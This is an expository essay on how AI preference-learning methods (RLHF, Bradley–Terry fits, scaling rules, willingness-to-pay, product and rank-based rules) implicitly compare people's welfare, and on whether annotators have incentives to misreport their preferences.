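Harsanyi's aggregation theorem concerns preferences over lotteries, which are gambles whose outcomes affect everyone. It has three premises:

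1. Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, so a utility function $u_i$ represents them and the value of a lottery to that person is its average utility.
2. The preferences of society, or of an AI system acting for it, satisfy the same axioms, with a utility function $W$.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society.

The conclusion is that $W$ has the form

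$$W = c + w_1u_1 + w_2u_2 + \dots + w_nu_n.$$

The proof represents each lottery by a list of everyone's utilities from it. Two lotteries with the same list leave everyone indifferent, so by the third premise they have the same value to society. The value $W$ therefore depends only on the list. If a coin toss decides between two lotteries, the new list lies halfway between the old ones by the first premise, and the value to society lies halfway between the old values by the second. With other odds, the new list and value are averages weighted by those odds. A function with this property is a weighted sum plus a constant. If society must also prefer whatever everyone prefers, the weights can be chosen so that none is negative.

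The running example shows why the theorem leaves the weights open. Suppose each majority member has a weight of 1. B wins if each minority member also has a weight of 1, and A wins if each has a weight of 0.25. Both sets of weights satisfy all three premises, because people are not unanimous about A and B. The weight of a minority member relative to a majority member has the same role as $k$, with the same threshold of 0.375. Equal weights have no definite meaning until someone fixes the scale of each person's utilities, because multiplying a person's utilities by 10 and dividing her weight by 10 leaves the sum unchanged.

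Harsanyi's other argument, in which a person imagines that she is equally likely to be anyone, depends on an interpersonal comparison, though it appears to supply equal weights. She first has to judge whether she would rather be a member of the majority who gets B or a member of the minority who gets A. Two people who imagine this carefully may still disagree, unless they know enough about human psychology to settle it.

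Sen also objected that the theorem's utilities describe how people choose between gambles and need not measure how well off they are. The economist John Weymark later developed this objection. Suppose everyone is cautious and chooses to maximise the average square root of their welfare. A person would then be indifferent between a welfare of 4 for certain and a coin flip between 0 and 16, because both give an average square root of 2. An observer who follows the usual method would place the utility of 4 halfway between the utilities of 0 and 16, although 4 is only a quarter of the way up in welfare.

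This can change which outcome ranks higher. Suppose one outcome gives two people a welfare of 16 and 0, and another gives them 9 and 4. Total welfare is higher in the first, by 16 to 13, but the sum of their utilities is higher in the second, by 5 to 4. With equal weights, a planner who applies Harsanyi's theorem would choose the second, so maximising a sum of these utilities isn't the same as maximising total welfare. Sen and Weymark conclude that the theorem shows how to represent certain social preferences but doesn't establish utilitarianism.

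Defenders of Harsanyi can reply that "twice as large a benefit" has no clear meaning apart from the risks people would take to get it. On that view, the square-root example assumes a quantity of welfare that doesn't exist. A desire theorist can accept this reply more easily than a hedonist, who thinks a pleasure has some intensity whether or not anyone would gamble on it.

Applying the theorem to AI training data requires another assumption. Wojtowicz and colleagues infer utilities from how consistently people choose between pairs of options, not from their choices between gambles. The theorem supports adding these utilities only if both methods would give the same results, which it does not guarantee.

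### The comparisons inside votes and reward models

A majority vote gives each person the same influence, regardless of what they have at stake. Someone can defend it as a fair procedure without comparing people's welfare, but defending it as a way to promote welfare requires comparing the winners' stakes with the losers'. If a share $m$ of people prefer the winning response, it produces more total welfare only if the losers' average stake is less than $m/(1-m)$ times the winners'. That limit is about 1.04 times for a 51% majority, 1.5 times for 60%, and 9 times for 90%. A lopsided vote is therefore decent evidence about total welfare even when comparisons are rough, but a close vote is very poor evidence.

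The Borda count becomes a sum of utilities if we assume that each step in a ranking is worth the same to everyone. With the clumsier version of B included, each of the 6 people gives A 2 points and B 1, while each of the 4 gives B 2 and A none, so B wins 14 to 12. People can use the Borda count without assuming equal steps, but they need some assumption of this kind to call its winner best for welfare.

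Bradley–Terry models also compare people, though less obviously. Suppose two annotators, Ana and Ben, care equally about their answers. Ana prefers A by 1 unit, and Ben prefers B by 1 unit. Ana is working late in her second language and has a choice precision of 1, while Ben is well rested and has a choice precision of 3. So Ana picks A about 73% of the time, and Ben picks B about 95% of the time.

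A developer who fits each person's utilities with precision fixed at 1 will conclude that Ana prefers A by 1 unit and Ben prefers B by 3. B then wins by 2 units, although the true totals are tied. If Ben had been tired instead of Ana, A would have won by the same margin. Pooling their clicks doesn't avoid the problem, because A gets only about 39% of them.

Nobody can detect the mistake from the choices alone. Precision and utility enter the formula only as a product, $\beta\,(u(A)-u(B))$, so a precision of 3 with a utility difference of 1 predicts the same choices as a precision of 1 with a utility difference of 3. Asking Ben more questions of the same kind doesn't help, because his precision multiplies the utility difference in all of them. His answers might show that he cares twice as much about frankness as about length, but not how his concern for either compares with Ana's.

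Without the assumption of equal precision, the data leave a separate unknown multiplier for each person, and Sen showed that Arrow's problem returns in that case. Assuming equal precision supplies the missing comparison between people, and a developer can make that assumption just by keeping the default setting of 1.

Differences in consistency can also reverse the running example. Suppose the majority's annotators have a precision of 3 and the minority's have a precision of 1, perhaps because the interface isn't in the minority's first language. Individual fits at a common precision of 1 would then give preferences of 3 and 4 units instead of 1 and 4, and the average would favour A:

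$$0.6 \times 3 - 0.4 \times 4 = +0.2.$$

The developer has in effect set $k$ to 1/3, just below the threshold of 0.375, without deciding to count the minority for less.

The developer could try to measure each person's precision separately, for example by including questions with obvious answers and counting mistakes. But someone may get these questions wrong because she is careless or because she doesn't care about them. To attribute the mistakes to carelessness, the developer has to assume that everyone cares equally about these questions, which is another comparison between people.

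The way each person's weights are fitted can also affect how people are compared. Wojtowicz and colleagues use a standard penalty on large weights, which has more effect on people who give fewer answers. For example, suppose someone always picks the response with more of a certain feature, and the two responses always differ by 1 unit of it. With a penalty of the size they use, her fitted weight is about 2.1 after 20 answers and about 3.9 after 200, so she seems to care nearly twice as much because she answered more questions. This matters little for the kidney and food data, where people answered similar numbers of questions, but it could affect the welfare figures for the other two datasets.

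Some of the differences in strength that Wojtowicz and colleagues found between people may also be differences in consistency. If one respondent's weights in the kidney study are all half of another's, the two have the same priorities, but we can't tell from their choices whether the first cares less or makes more mistakes.

### Whether matching preferences avoids comparison

Someone can defend equal votes without comparing people's welfare if they make no claim about welfare. They still have to explain why people with very different stakes should have equal influence, but that is a moral argument about fairness. The objection that a vote ignores the minority's larger loss challenges this position directly rather than exposing a hidden assumption in it, and it relies on a comparison that the defender may refuse to make.

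Harsanyi and Russell can't use this defence. Adding up satisfied preferences requires comparable units, as adding up happiness does, because someone still has to say how large one person's unit is compared with another's.

Methods that learn from pooled clicks fall between giving everyone an equal vote and measuring people's stakes, because they give more weight to people who answer consistently. If two people answer equally often, and one clicks at random while the other always favors the same option, only the second person's clicks shift the result on average, and they count as a full vote. This is also true of Nash learning, because its preference model estimates the same pooled shares. These methods give everyone an equal vote only if everyone is equally consistent, and they measure people's stakes only if consistency reflects those stakes.

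The usual contrast between the two criteria is therefore misleading. A welfare-based criterion requires its users to state how they compare people, and they can vary that comparison. Preference matching doesn't require comparing people, but the common ways of training a model on preferences do so anyway, through the precision, the penalty and the number of answers each person gives, where few people will look for a comparison.

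Robbins thought that totals such as national income rest on conventions rather than scientific findings, but he did not object to calculating them as long as people understood this. A developer could likewise publish the range of comparisons over which a result holds. In the running example, it would report that B is better for average welfare if one unit for a member of the minority is worth more than 0.375 units for a member of the majority. Critics could then argue about whether that condition is true.

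## Ways to compare people, and ways to avoid it

A developer who reports that B is better only under some ways of comparing people still has to decide how to respond. They can look for a common unit, based on each person's range of preferences, money or ratings of wellbeing, or they can use a rule that doesn't need one.

### Equal ranges and equal variances

Range scaling stretches or shrinks everyone's utilities until each person's best option is worth 1 and her worst is worth 0. In the running example, this leaves the majority's preference at 1 and shrinks the minority's from 4 to 1. The average change from giving A instead of B becomes

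$$0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 1 = +0.2,$$

so A wins. With two options, everyone who isn't indifferent ends up with a preference of size 1, so range scaling reduces to a majority vote. Variance scaling divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation. Here it gives everyone a preference of size 2, and A wins again.

Scaling works better when it covers many questions at once. On the second question, each of the 6 prefers P to Q by 3, and each of the 4 prefers Q to P by 1. Over both questions, each member of the majority has 4 units at stake and each member of the minority has 5. After range scaling, each majority member's stakes are 0.25 and 0.75, and each minority member's are 0.8 and 0.2. B then wins the first question, because 0.6 × 0.25 − 0.4 × 0.8 = −0.17, and P wins the second, because 0.6 × 0.75 − 0.4 × 0.2 = +0.37. Adding up the original utilities gives the same result. In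 effect, everyone has the same total influence, and most of each person's influence goes to the question that matters most to her.

The method fails when one group has more at stake on everything. If the minority's stakes were 4 and 12 instead of 4 and 1, they would be four times the majority's on both questions. Range scaling would remove that difference, and the majority would win both times.

The result also depends on which options are on the list. Suppose the developer adds a third response to the first question, and nobody ranks it first. The majority likes it 1 unit less than B, and the minority puts it halfway between A and B. The majority's range doubles, so its preference for A over B shrinks to 0.5. A's score minus B's is now 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.1, so B wins instead of A.

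Range and variance scaling can also disagree. For example, suppose one person loves one of ten options and is indifferent between the other nine, while another person likes five of them equally and dislikes the other five equally. Range scaling gives both people a gap of 1 between what they like and what they don't. Variance scaling gives the first person a gap of about 3.3 and the second a gap of 2, because the first person's utilities vary less across the ten options. *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons* (MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2020) favours variance scaling as the better way to give everyone an equal say.

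### A heart-transplant study

For *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues asked 26 people from academic communities to compare hypothetical results of the US system for allocating donor hearts. Each result had six measures, including years of life gained per heart, survival on the waiting list, transplant rates for two disadvantaged groups, and the distance each heart travels. After about 40 comparisons per person, the researchers could estimate how much weight each person gave each measure.

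The comparisons reveal only the ratios between a person's six weights. Zilberstein and colleagues therefore scale each person's weights so that their squares add up to 1, then average each weight across people. They acknowledge that averaging "requires fixing a common normalization" and mention the alternative of making each person's weights add up to 1.

The two normalisations correspond to the two kinds of scaling. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, so weights that add up to 1 would give everyone the same range if every combination of scores were possible. Weights whose squares add up to 1 would give everyone the same variance if the measures varied independently and by similar amounts.

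The choice between them can change whether a policy counts as an improvement. Suppose there are two measures, and one respondent cares only about the first while another cares equally about both. If each respondent's weights have length one, the average weights are about 0.85 on the first measure and 0.35 on the second. If each respondent's weights add up to 1, the averages are 0.75 and 0.25. A policy that lowers the first measure by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.27 is an improvement with the length-one weights but not with the weights that add up to 1.

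Some of the study's conclusions don't depend on this choice. In simulations using 2019 records, the policy trained on the averaged weights did better than current US policy on five of the six measures. For example, it gained 10.1 years of life per heart, compared with 4.5. It did worse only on distance, which respondents considered the least important. Almost any way of combining these respondents' views would therefore favour it over current policy. The result is closer, and depends more on the weights, when the alternative is a policy that gives each heart to the patient with the most years to gain. That policy gains slightly more years but gives fewer transplants to disadvantaged patients.

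Scaling each person's weights also corrects the error in the case of Ana and Ben, the two annotators who cared equally but answered with different consistency. Their estimated preferences of 1 and 3 units would both become 1, correctly producing a tie. But scaling would produce the same tie if Ben did care three times as much.

### Willingness to pay

Money seems a more natural common unit. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) propose asking annotators how much they would pay to receive the response they prefer instead of the alternative. They argue that developers need this cardinal feedback, which measures the strength of a preference, because choices between responses aren't enough to identify the best model.

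In their proof, one model gives the better answer to a medical question, and another gives the better answer to a question where only style matters. One developer cares more about the medical question and a second cares more about style, but they agree on which answer to each question is better, so they supply identical comparisons. A training method that uses only those comparisons has to choose the same model for both developers, which will be the wrong model for one of them.

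The theorem assumes that people make no mistakes when they compare responses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, how often they make mistakes would reveal something about how much they care. Whitfill and Slocum reply that nearly everyone would choose safe medical advice over dangerous advice, just as nearly everyone would choose a text without an obvious spelling mistake, although the stakes are very different. Most datasets also contain only one comparison for each pair of responses, so a developer can't observe how often people make mistakes.

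To test the proposal, Whitfill and Slocum hired five people to judge more than 25,000 pairs of responses. The labelers stated the most they would pay for the better response, though no money changed hands. For some of the data, they instead rated each improvement relative to a reference improvement with a value of 1. Labelers reported that giving an amount took 6–10% longer than picking the better response. Whitfill and Slocum then changed DPO, the training method that learns directly from comparisons, so that it fits the stated amounts instead of wins and losses.

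In one experiment, labelers compared two models that differed on only three prompts. Training on amounts favoured the model the labeler preferred in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, training on amounts succeeded 92% of the time and DPO 33%, with ties counting as a success for both. This is the most direct evidence for the method because people judged the models as a whole, but a real model has to answer far more than three prompts.

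Whitfill and Slocum also trained a 7-billion-parameter language model with each method. On new pairs, both versions favoured the better response only slightly more than half the time (51.6% for the version trained on amounts and 51.1% for ordinary DPO). When each pair was weighted by the amount the labeler would pay, the gap widened (56.7% against 52.8%). The version trained on amounts did worse on differences of style (55.6% against 66.7%), so it gave up some accuracy on minor points to do better on important ones, as the method is designed to do. Against GPT-4 on a standard benchmark, it won 5.9% of the time and ordinary DPO won 3.8%.

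These results suggest that stated amounts help indicate which improvements matter most. The results don't show that a dollar means the same to two people, but Whitfill and Slocum don't need it to, because they aim to serve a single developer's preference. Before pooling the data, they divide each labeler's amounts by that labeler's standard deviation, on the grounds that multiplying a reward by a constant doesn't change which model is best. That is true for one person's rewards, but dividing different people's amounts by different constants can change the pooled result. The division also turns the method back into variance scaling, so someone who would pay ten times as much for everything has no more influence than anyone else.

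### Wealth and distributional weights

If the developer leaves the dollars as they are, people with more money have more influence. Suppose each member of the majority would pay \$3 for A and each member of the minority would pay \$4 for B. In dollars, the average favours A:

$$0.6 \times 3 - 0.4 \times 4 = +0.2.$$

But suppose the minority is poorer, so a dollar is worth three times as much to each of its members. If \$3 is worth 1 unit of welfare to someone in the majority, \$4 is worth 4 units to someone in the minority. These are the original stakes, so B is better by 1.0. The same problem arises if a member of the minority has only \$4 to spare, since she can't offer more however much she stands to lose.

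Economists repair this with distributional weights, which multiply each person's dollars by an estimate of what a dollar is worth to her. With a weight of 3 for the minority, the total becomes 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 3 × 4 = −3.0 in majority dollars, and B wins. In this example, any weight above 1.125 is enough. A common formula is

$$\text{weight} = \left(\frac{\text{reference income}}{\text{person's income}}\right)^{\eta},$$

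where $\eta$ says how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. The British government's guide to appraising policies, HM Treasury's *Green Book* (2022), uses a value of 1.3. Someone with half the reference income then gets a weight of about 2.5. For a dollar to be worth three times as much to the minority, the majority would have to earn about 2.3 times as much, but B would win even if the majority earned only about 10% more.

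Economists estimate $\eta$ from evidence such as how people save and which risks they take. Each of those choices concerns one person's own money, so the evidence doesn't show that two people with the same income get the same benefit from a dollar. Distributional weights rest on the assumption that they do, and also leave out differences in need, as when one of two people on the same salary has to pay for a carer. The weights therefore let economists state a comparison between people and apply it consistently, but not measure it.

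A developer can avoid income weights by giving everyone the same number of tokens to spend across many questions. Whitfill and Slocum suggest studying fixed budgets, though only to measure preferences better. Equal budgets share a weakness with range scaling, because both give a group no extra weight when it has more at stake on every question.

### Ratings of wellbeing

Ratings of life satisfaction avoid the problem of wealth. Suppose people use a model for some months and then rate their lives from 0 to 10. A model that gives A raises the ratings of the majority (60%) by 0.1 and lowers those of the minority (40%) by 0.4, compared with a model that gives B. The average change is 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = −0.1, so B is better if a point means the same to everyone.

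People can use such a scale differently in two ways. Someone may give higher numbers than others for the same level of wellbeing. This cancels out when a researcher compares two ratings from the same person, so it doesn't affect the sum, but it does affect a rule that protects whoever is worst off. Someone may also use a narrower part of the scale. If the minority's ratings move only a quarter as far as other people's for the same change in wellbeing, they fall by 0.1 points instead of 0.4. The average change is then +0.02, and A appears better.

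There is good evidence that people use these scales differently. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, gave about 3,350 online workers calibration questions, which should have the same answer for everyone. People answered them quite differently, and the differences were related to demographics, so a larger sample won't necessarily remove them. Correcting for these differences changed the results of some standard analyses of wellbeing but not others.

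Bond and Lang (2019) point out in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* that even if everyone uses the scale the same way, the step from 3 to 4 may not represent the same change in happiness as the step from 8 to 9. In nine areas of happiness research, they found that a plausible stretching of the scale could reverse the standard result. However, Kaiser and Oswald (2022) found in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* that people who give lower ratings to their job, partner or home are more likely to leave, and that the relationship is close to a straight line. This suggests that the steps are roughly equal on average, though two people with the same rating may still feel differently.

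Calibration questions are one way to correct ratings, and vignettes are another. Vignettes are short descriptions of other people's lives that everyone rates. Suppose the majority rate three of these lives at 2, 5 and 8, while the minority rate the same lives at 4, 5 and 6. The minority's ratings are a third as spread out, so a researcher can multiply their changes by 3. In the example where the minority's ratings fell by 0.1, the corrected fall is 0.3. The average change becomes 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.3 = −0.06, so B is again the better response.

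Vignettes work only if everyone understands the descriptions the same way and rates them by the standards they use for their own lives. For example, a person who values solitude may think a described hermit is happy, so her high rating reflects her values rather than how she uses the scale. Even a perfect correction would only align how people report their wellbeing. A sceptic like Robbins could still ask whether two people with the same corrected rating feel the same.

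### Preferences about being someone else

In Harsanyi's approach, a judge compares people directly, using extended preferences. An extended preference is a preference between being one person in one situation and being another person in another. The judge has to imagine having the other person's tastes and circumstances, not just being in those circumstances with her own tastes.

A developer can use gambles to find out how large the judge thinks each group's stake is. The judge compares a world where the model gives A with one where it gives B. In both, she has a chance $q$ of being a member of the majority and otherwise becomes a member of the minority. If the majority gains $g$ from A and the minority loses $l$, the judge is indifferent when

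$$q \times g = (1-q) \times l.$$

A judge who accepts the running example's stakes of 1 and 4 is indifferent between A and B at $q = 0.8$. A judge who thinks that the minority exaggerates how bad A is, and that both groups have equal stakes, is indifferent at 0.5. Since the majority makes up 60% of the population, the first judge favours B and the second favours A.

The developer then has to decide whose judgement to use. Averaging the judges' answers requires putting them on a common scale, which raises the original problem again. Harsanyi thought that fully informed judges would agree, because the same psychological laws explain everyone's preferences. Broome (1993), in *A Cause of Preference is Not an Object of Preference*, objects that this confuses what causes people's preferences with what the preferences are about. Two judges could agree about how a religious upbringing shapes someone's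 desires and still disagree about whether they would rather have had one.

*Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2018) defends the idea of extended preferences against the charge that it makes no sense, but concludes that it doesn't give desire theorists the comparisons they need. Extended preferences may still be useful as a record of what a panel of judges believes about other people. If nearly all the judges in the running example were indifferent at some $q$ above 0.6, a developer would have a reason to give B, and critics could ask the judges to explain their preferences.

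### The product rule

The product of gains needs no common unit if the baseline is each person's worst option. In the running example, it gives A 60% of the time. The general version allows each person $i$ a weight $w_i$ and maximises

$$\prod_i (\text{gain of person } i)^{w_i}.$$

Rescaling a person's utilities doesn't change the result, but changing the weights does. On a single question with two responses, A's chance equals the share of the total weight that belongs to people who prefer A. If each minority member has twice the weight of a majority member, A's chance falls to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.8), or about 43%. Someone who wants the minority's larger stake to count can therefore give its members more weight, but must justify the weights like any other comparison between people.

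Over several questions, the product rule does respond to how strongly people feel. When it decides between A and B and between P and Q together, it always chooses B and P. Each member of the majority then gets 3 of the 4 units she has at stake, and each member of the minority gets 4 of her 5. The rule uses only comparisons within each person's life, such as how much more members of the minority care about the first question than about the second.

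The baseline is easy to get wrong. Zhong and colleagues apply the product rule to RLHF with several parties, but they measure rewards from a fixed constant, which keeps every reward positive, instead of from each party's worst option. They note that changing the constant can change which model is best. They consider only models that always give the same response to a given prompt, but the effect is easiest to see with a lottery. If we add a constant $C$ to everybody's utilities in the running example, the best chance of giving A is

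$$p = 0.6 - \frac{C}{4},$$

or zero once $C$ reaches 2.4. With $C = 1$, A's chance is 35%, and if the minority's stake were 40 instead of 4, it would be about 22%. The minority's scale matters again, so a developer who adds a convenient constant is comparing people after all.

*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) studies a family of rules that ranges from the lowest value to the sum, with the product in between. Its method produces a small set of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for every rule in the family, so decision-makers can see what each rule would do before choosing. But the method assumes that everyone's rewards lie between the same positive bounds, which already puts people on a shared scale.

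### Counting the policies a person likes less

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, use ranks to avoid needing a common unit for different people's utilities. For each person, they ask what share of all possible policies she likes less than a given policy. Stretching or shifting her utilities doesn't change this share. There are infinitely many policies, because a model can give each response with any probability, so the method measures their volume instead of counting them.

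In the running example, a policy is just the chance $p$ of giving A. Someone in the majority likes every policy with a lower chance of A less, so her share is $p$. The share for someone in the minority is $1 - p$. Alamdari and colleagues apply several rules to these shares, and three of them give different answers here:

- **Max-quantile** makes the lowest share as high as possible. It gives A 50% of the time, regardless of how many people prefer it.
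- **The proportional veto core** allows any group of people to rule out a share of the policies equal to its share of the population. The 6 rule out every policy that gives A less than 60% of the time, and the 4 rule out every policy that gives it more than 60% of the time. Only 60% is left.
- **The Borda count** adds up the shares. The average is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), which is highest when the model always gives A.

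A developer who has agreed to use ranks therefore still has to choose between a coin flip, a proportional lottery and a majority vote. As with the product rule, adding more questions helps. With both the question about A and B and the question about P and Q, the Borda count selects the policy of always giving B and P. Each member of the majority ranks this policy above 83% of possible policies, and each member of the minority ranks it above 87.5%.

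The max-quantile rule guarantees a policy that each person likes at least as much as 1/e of all policies, or about 37%, however many people there are and whatever they want. The proof uses the average of all possible policies, which is the centre of mass of the set they form. A person's utility is linear in the policy, so the policies she likes exactly as much as the average one form a flat cut through that centre. Branko Grünbaum proved that any such cut leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. For a single question, the guarantee rises to one half if there are two possible responses and 4/9 if there are three. If three people each want a different one of the three responses, no policy can do better than 4/9 for all of them.

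The guarantee doesn't reflect how much anyone cares, and it depends on how the developer counts policies. Suppose the model can word A in two ways that everyone finds equally good. More of the possible policies now give A a high chance, so a policy needs a higher chance of A to keep the same rank. The max-quantile rule then gives some version of A about 71% of the time instead of 50%, and the veto core gives it about 77% instead of 60%. Near-duplicates can therefore change the result here, just as they can change the ranking in ordinary reward learning.

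These methods are also limited by how much computation they need. Alamdari and colleagues give efficient methods for the veto core and max-quantile, provided a computer can estimate volumes. They prove that finding the policy with the most first choices, even approximately, is computationally intractable under a standard assumption. How hard the Borda count is to compute remains an open question. In their experiments, each problem had 243 situations, six possible actions and at most ten people. Every rule took less than ten minutes to run, after up to two hours of sampling half a million random policies. They say that problems with more than thousands of people, situations or actions will need better algorithms, and a chatbot has vastly more than thousands of possible responses.

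The experiments involved an inspector who could visit only one of five warehouses at a time. In one version, each of five people cared about a different warehouse, and the researchers drew the size of each person's rewards at random. They then put everyone's results on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured inequality with the Gini index, where 0 means perfect equality.

| Rule | Inequality (Gini index) | Average of results (geometric mean) |
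|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Lowest reward | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Borda count | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 |

Maximising the sum almost ignored one of the people. This is a serious fault if the sizes of the rewards are meaningless, as they were here. But if one person's rewards were larger because she had more to lose, serving her first might be right. The measure of success also scores everyone on the same range, so it favours rules that ignore differences in stakes. The experiment shows what happens when a developer adds up numbers that aren't comparable, but it doesn't show whether comparable numbers would have been worth using.

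### The cost of a wrong comparison and of none

The running example shows how much welfare each method can lose. The table gives average welfare in majority units, relative to a coin flip. As before, one unit of welfare for a minority member equals $k$ units for a majority member.

| Method | Chance of A | If k = 1 | If k = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range or variance scaling, unweighted dollars, or Borda count over policies | 100% | −0.5 | +0.1 |
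| Product of gains, or veto core | 60% | −0.1 | +0.02 |
| Max-quantile | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Dollars with a weight of 3 for the minority | 0% | +0.5 | −0.1 |

If $k$ is 1, range scaling falls 1.0 short of the best response. If $k$ is 0.25, the weighted dollars fall only 0.2 short. In this example, then, ignoring a real difference in stakes is worse than counting one that doesn't exist. In both cases, the lotteries do better than the worst choice but not as well as the best one.

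A wrong unit can do much more harm when it favours the people who have less at stake. Suppose one rich person in ten would pay \$100 for A and the other nine would pay \$10 each for B. Measured in dollars, A wins by \$100 to \$90. But if a dollar is worth ten times as much to each of the nine, their combined stake is nine times the rich person's, and A is a much worse choice. B would have won 9–1 under range scaling, and the product rule would have chosen A only 10% of the time. Methods that equalise influence limit how much any one person's numbers can affect the result, whether those numbers are large because of wealth, an unusual way of using a scale, or exaggeration.

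Equal influence is less of a problem when people are asked about many questions, because they can show which ones matter most to them. This doesn't help people who have more at stake on every question. If an assistant serves both patients who depend on it for medical advice and people who use it for entertainment, equal budgets let the patients give medical questions more weight than their other concerns, but not more than other people can give to entertainment.

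## Whether people will report truthfully how much they care

A developer who wants patients' larger stakes to count could ask everyone how much each answer matters to them and add up the replies. But if a bigger number brings more influence, everyone has a reason to give a bigger number. In the running example, each member of the majority gains 1 unit from A. If each of them reports 3 units instead, and the minority answers truthfully, the sum becomes

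$$0.6 \times 3 - 0.4 \times 4 = +0.2,$$

so A wins. The lie gains each of the 6 one unit and costs each of the 4 four units. One person could even do it alone. Among ten people, the true totals are 6 for A and 16 for B, so a single member of the majority who reports 12 instead of 1 raises A's total to 17.

If everyone exaggerates by the same factor, B still wins. The result goes wrong when some people exaggerate more than others, or when the scale has a maximum. On a scale from 0 to 10, everyone who wants their option to win will report 10. The totals become 60 for A and 40 for B, so A wins, as it would in a majority vote.

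Equal budgets limit exaggeration but don't prevent it. In the example with two questions, each majority member has 25% of her stakes on the choice between A and B and 75% on the choice between P and Q. Each minority member's shares are 80% and 20%. If everyone reports honestly, B and P win. But P wins by enough that majority members can claim their shares are 55% and 45% without losing P. A then wins by 0.6 × 0.55 − 0.4 × 0.8 = +0.01, and the majority gets its way on both questions.

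### Exaggerating with clicks

Annotators who compare two responses don't report numbers, but they can exaggerate how much they care by picking their preferred response more consistently. At a choice precision of 1, a member of the majority picks A about 73% of the time. Suppose she picks it every time instead, and the trained model gives each response in proportion to how often annotators chose it. In a pool of ten annotators, she raises the chance of A by 2.7 percentage points, so she gains 0.027 units and each member of the minority loses 0.11. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when labels are noisy in this way, annotators always gain by answering as if their preferences were stronger, and the more they exaggerate, the more they gain.

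The people who care least have the most room to exaggerate. A member of the minority already picks B 98% of the time, so by exaggerating she can lower the chance of A by only 0.2 percentage points. If all ten people exaggerate as much as they can, A's share of the clicks rises from 44.6% to 60%, and the clicks lose the information that favoured B.

At a precision of 3, a member of the majority can add only 0.5 points by exaggerating, because she already picks A 95% of the time. When everyone always clicks on the response they prefer, no one can exaggerate any further, and Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that ordinary RLHF is then strategyproof, meaning that no one can gain by misreporting their preferences. But those labels contain no information about how much people care.

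Their result concerns a model that chooses between two responses at a time. If a developer trains a model to give the highest-scoring of three responses, people can gain by lying about their rankings. In an example where response C is a clumsier version of B, B beats A by 14 Borda points to 12. If three of the 6 people who favour A claim to prefer C to B, B drops to 11 points and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who linked reward learning to the Borda count, pointed out that this method gives annotators an incentive to misreport their preferences. Matching stated preferences is therefore also open to manipulation, even though nobody reports how strongly they feel.

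### Rules that make honesty the best policy

Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a family of strategyproof rules that treat each question separately. The developer uses only which response each person prefers, not how strongly they prefer it. An extra vote for a response never makes the model less likely to give it, and if everyone prefers the same response, the model always gives it. Examples include majority voting and giving each response with probability proportional to its votes. A person who votes for the response she doesn't want can only make that response more likely, so she does best by answering every question honestly.

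They also show that every strategyproof rule works like a menu. Other people's reports determine which models are on a person's menu, and the rule gives her the one that is best according to her own report. For a single question with two responses, how strongly someone prefers a response can't count. Someone who slightly prefers B and someone who desperately needs it would both choose the model on the menu with the highest chance of B. So unless a strategyproof rule charges people for influence, it can't give a member of the minority more say when she stands to lose 4,000 units than when she stands to lose 4.

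When there are several questions, a menu can let people trade influence on one question for influence on another. But it can't give extra influence to someone who has more at stake on every question, because multiplying all her stakes by 10 doesn't change which model she likes best.

Letting a randomly chosen person decide each question is also strategyproof. A person's answer matters only if she is chosen, and then she gets what she asked for. The developer has to fix everyone's chance of being chosen before seeing any answers.

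In the running example, this rule produces an average welfare of −0.1 instead of the possible +0.5. The loss is worse when a few people have a lot at stake and many have little. Suppose 99 people out of 100 prefer A by 1 unit, and the other person prefers B by 200. B is better by about 1 unit on average, but a randomly chosen person picks A 99% of the time. Average welfare is about −0.49 compared with a coin flip, close to the lowest possible. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in the worst case the rule achieves an arbitrarily small share of the attainable welfare, however the developer sets each person's chance of being chosen.

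The losses in their four datasets were between 16% and 42%, far from this worst case. The researchers also prove that the loss is small when individual preferences lie close to the average. When choices were very consistent, welfare varied less from person to person under this rule than under ordinary RLHF or the model with the highest average welfare.

These figures may understate the danger, because someone who always clicks on B produces the same data whether she would lose 10 units under A or 200. The pattern that makes a random decider fail could therefore exist without appearing in the data. The respondents also had little reason to exaggerate in a study, so the figures measure how much is lost by using the rule but not how much manipulation it would prevent.

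### Taking the median

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study labelers who misreport their preferences to steer the trained model. In one of their examples, one labeler cares only about one feature of a response, say detail, and another cares only about a second feature, say warmth. A balanced response has half a unit of each, while a dry one has three quarters of a unit of detail and no warmth. The balanced response is worth 0.5 to each labeler, so it has the higher total value, 1 compared with 0.75.

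But suppose the first labeler claims to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail. The balanced response then appears to be worth nothing to her, its total falls to 0.5, and the dry response wins. She gains 0.25 and the other labeler loses 0.5. A similar lie also works against a method that maximises the lowest utility, because the liar appears to be the worst off.

In the worst case that Kleine Buening and colleagues construct, only one labeler's favoured response has a certain feature. Nobody cares about the feature, but she pretends to care about it intensely, and her claim outweighs the true preferences of all the others combined. She gains almost nothing, and the group loses nearly all the welfare it could have had.

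Preventing every such lie also limits welfare. With $k$ labelers, a strategyproof method can achieve at most $1/k$ of the attainable welfare in the worst case. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result from the 1970s about voting with three or more options. Under this theorem, a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow the same voter or only choose between the same two options. A rule that uses chance must be a lottery over rules of these kinds.

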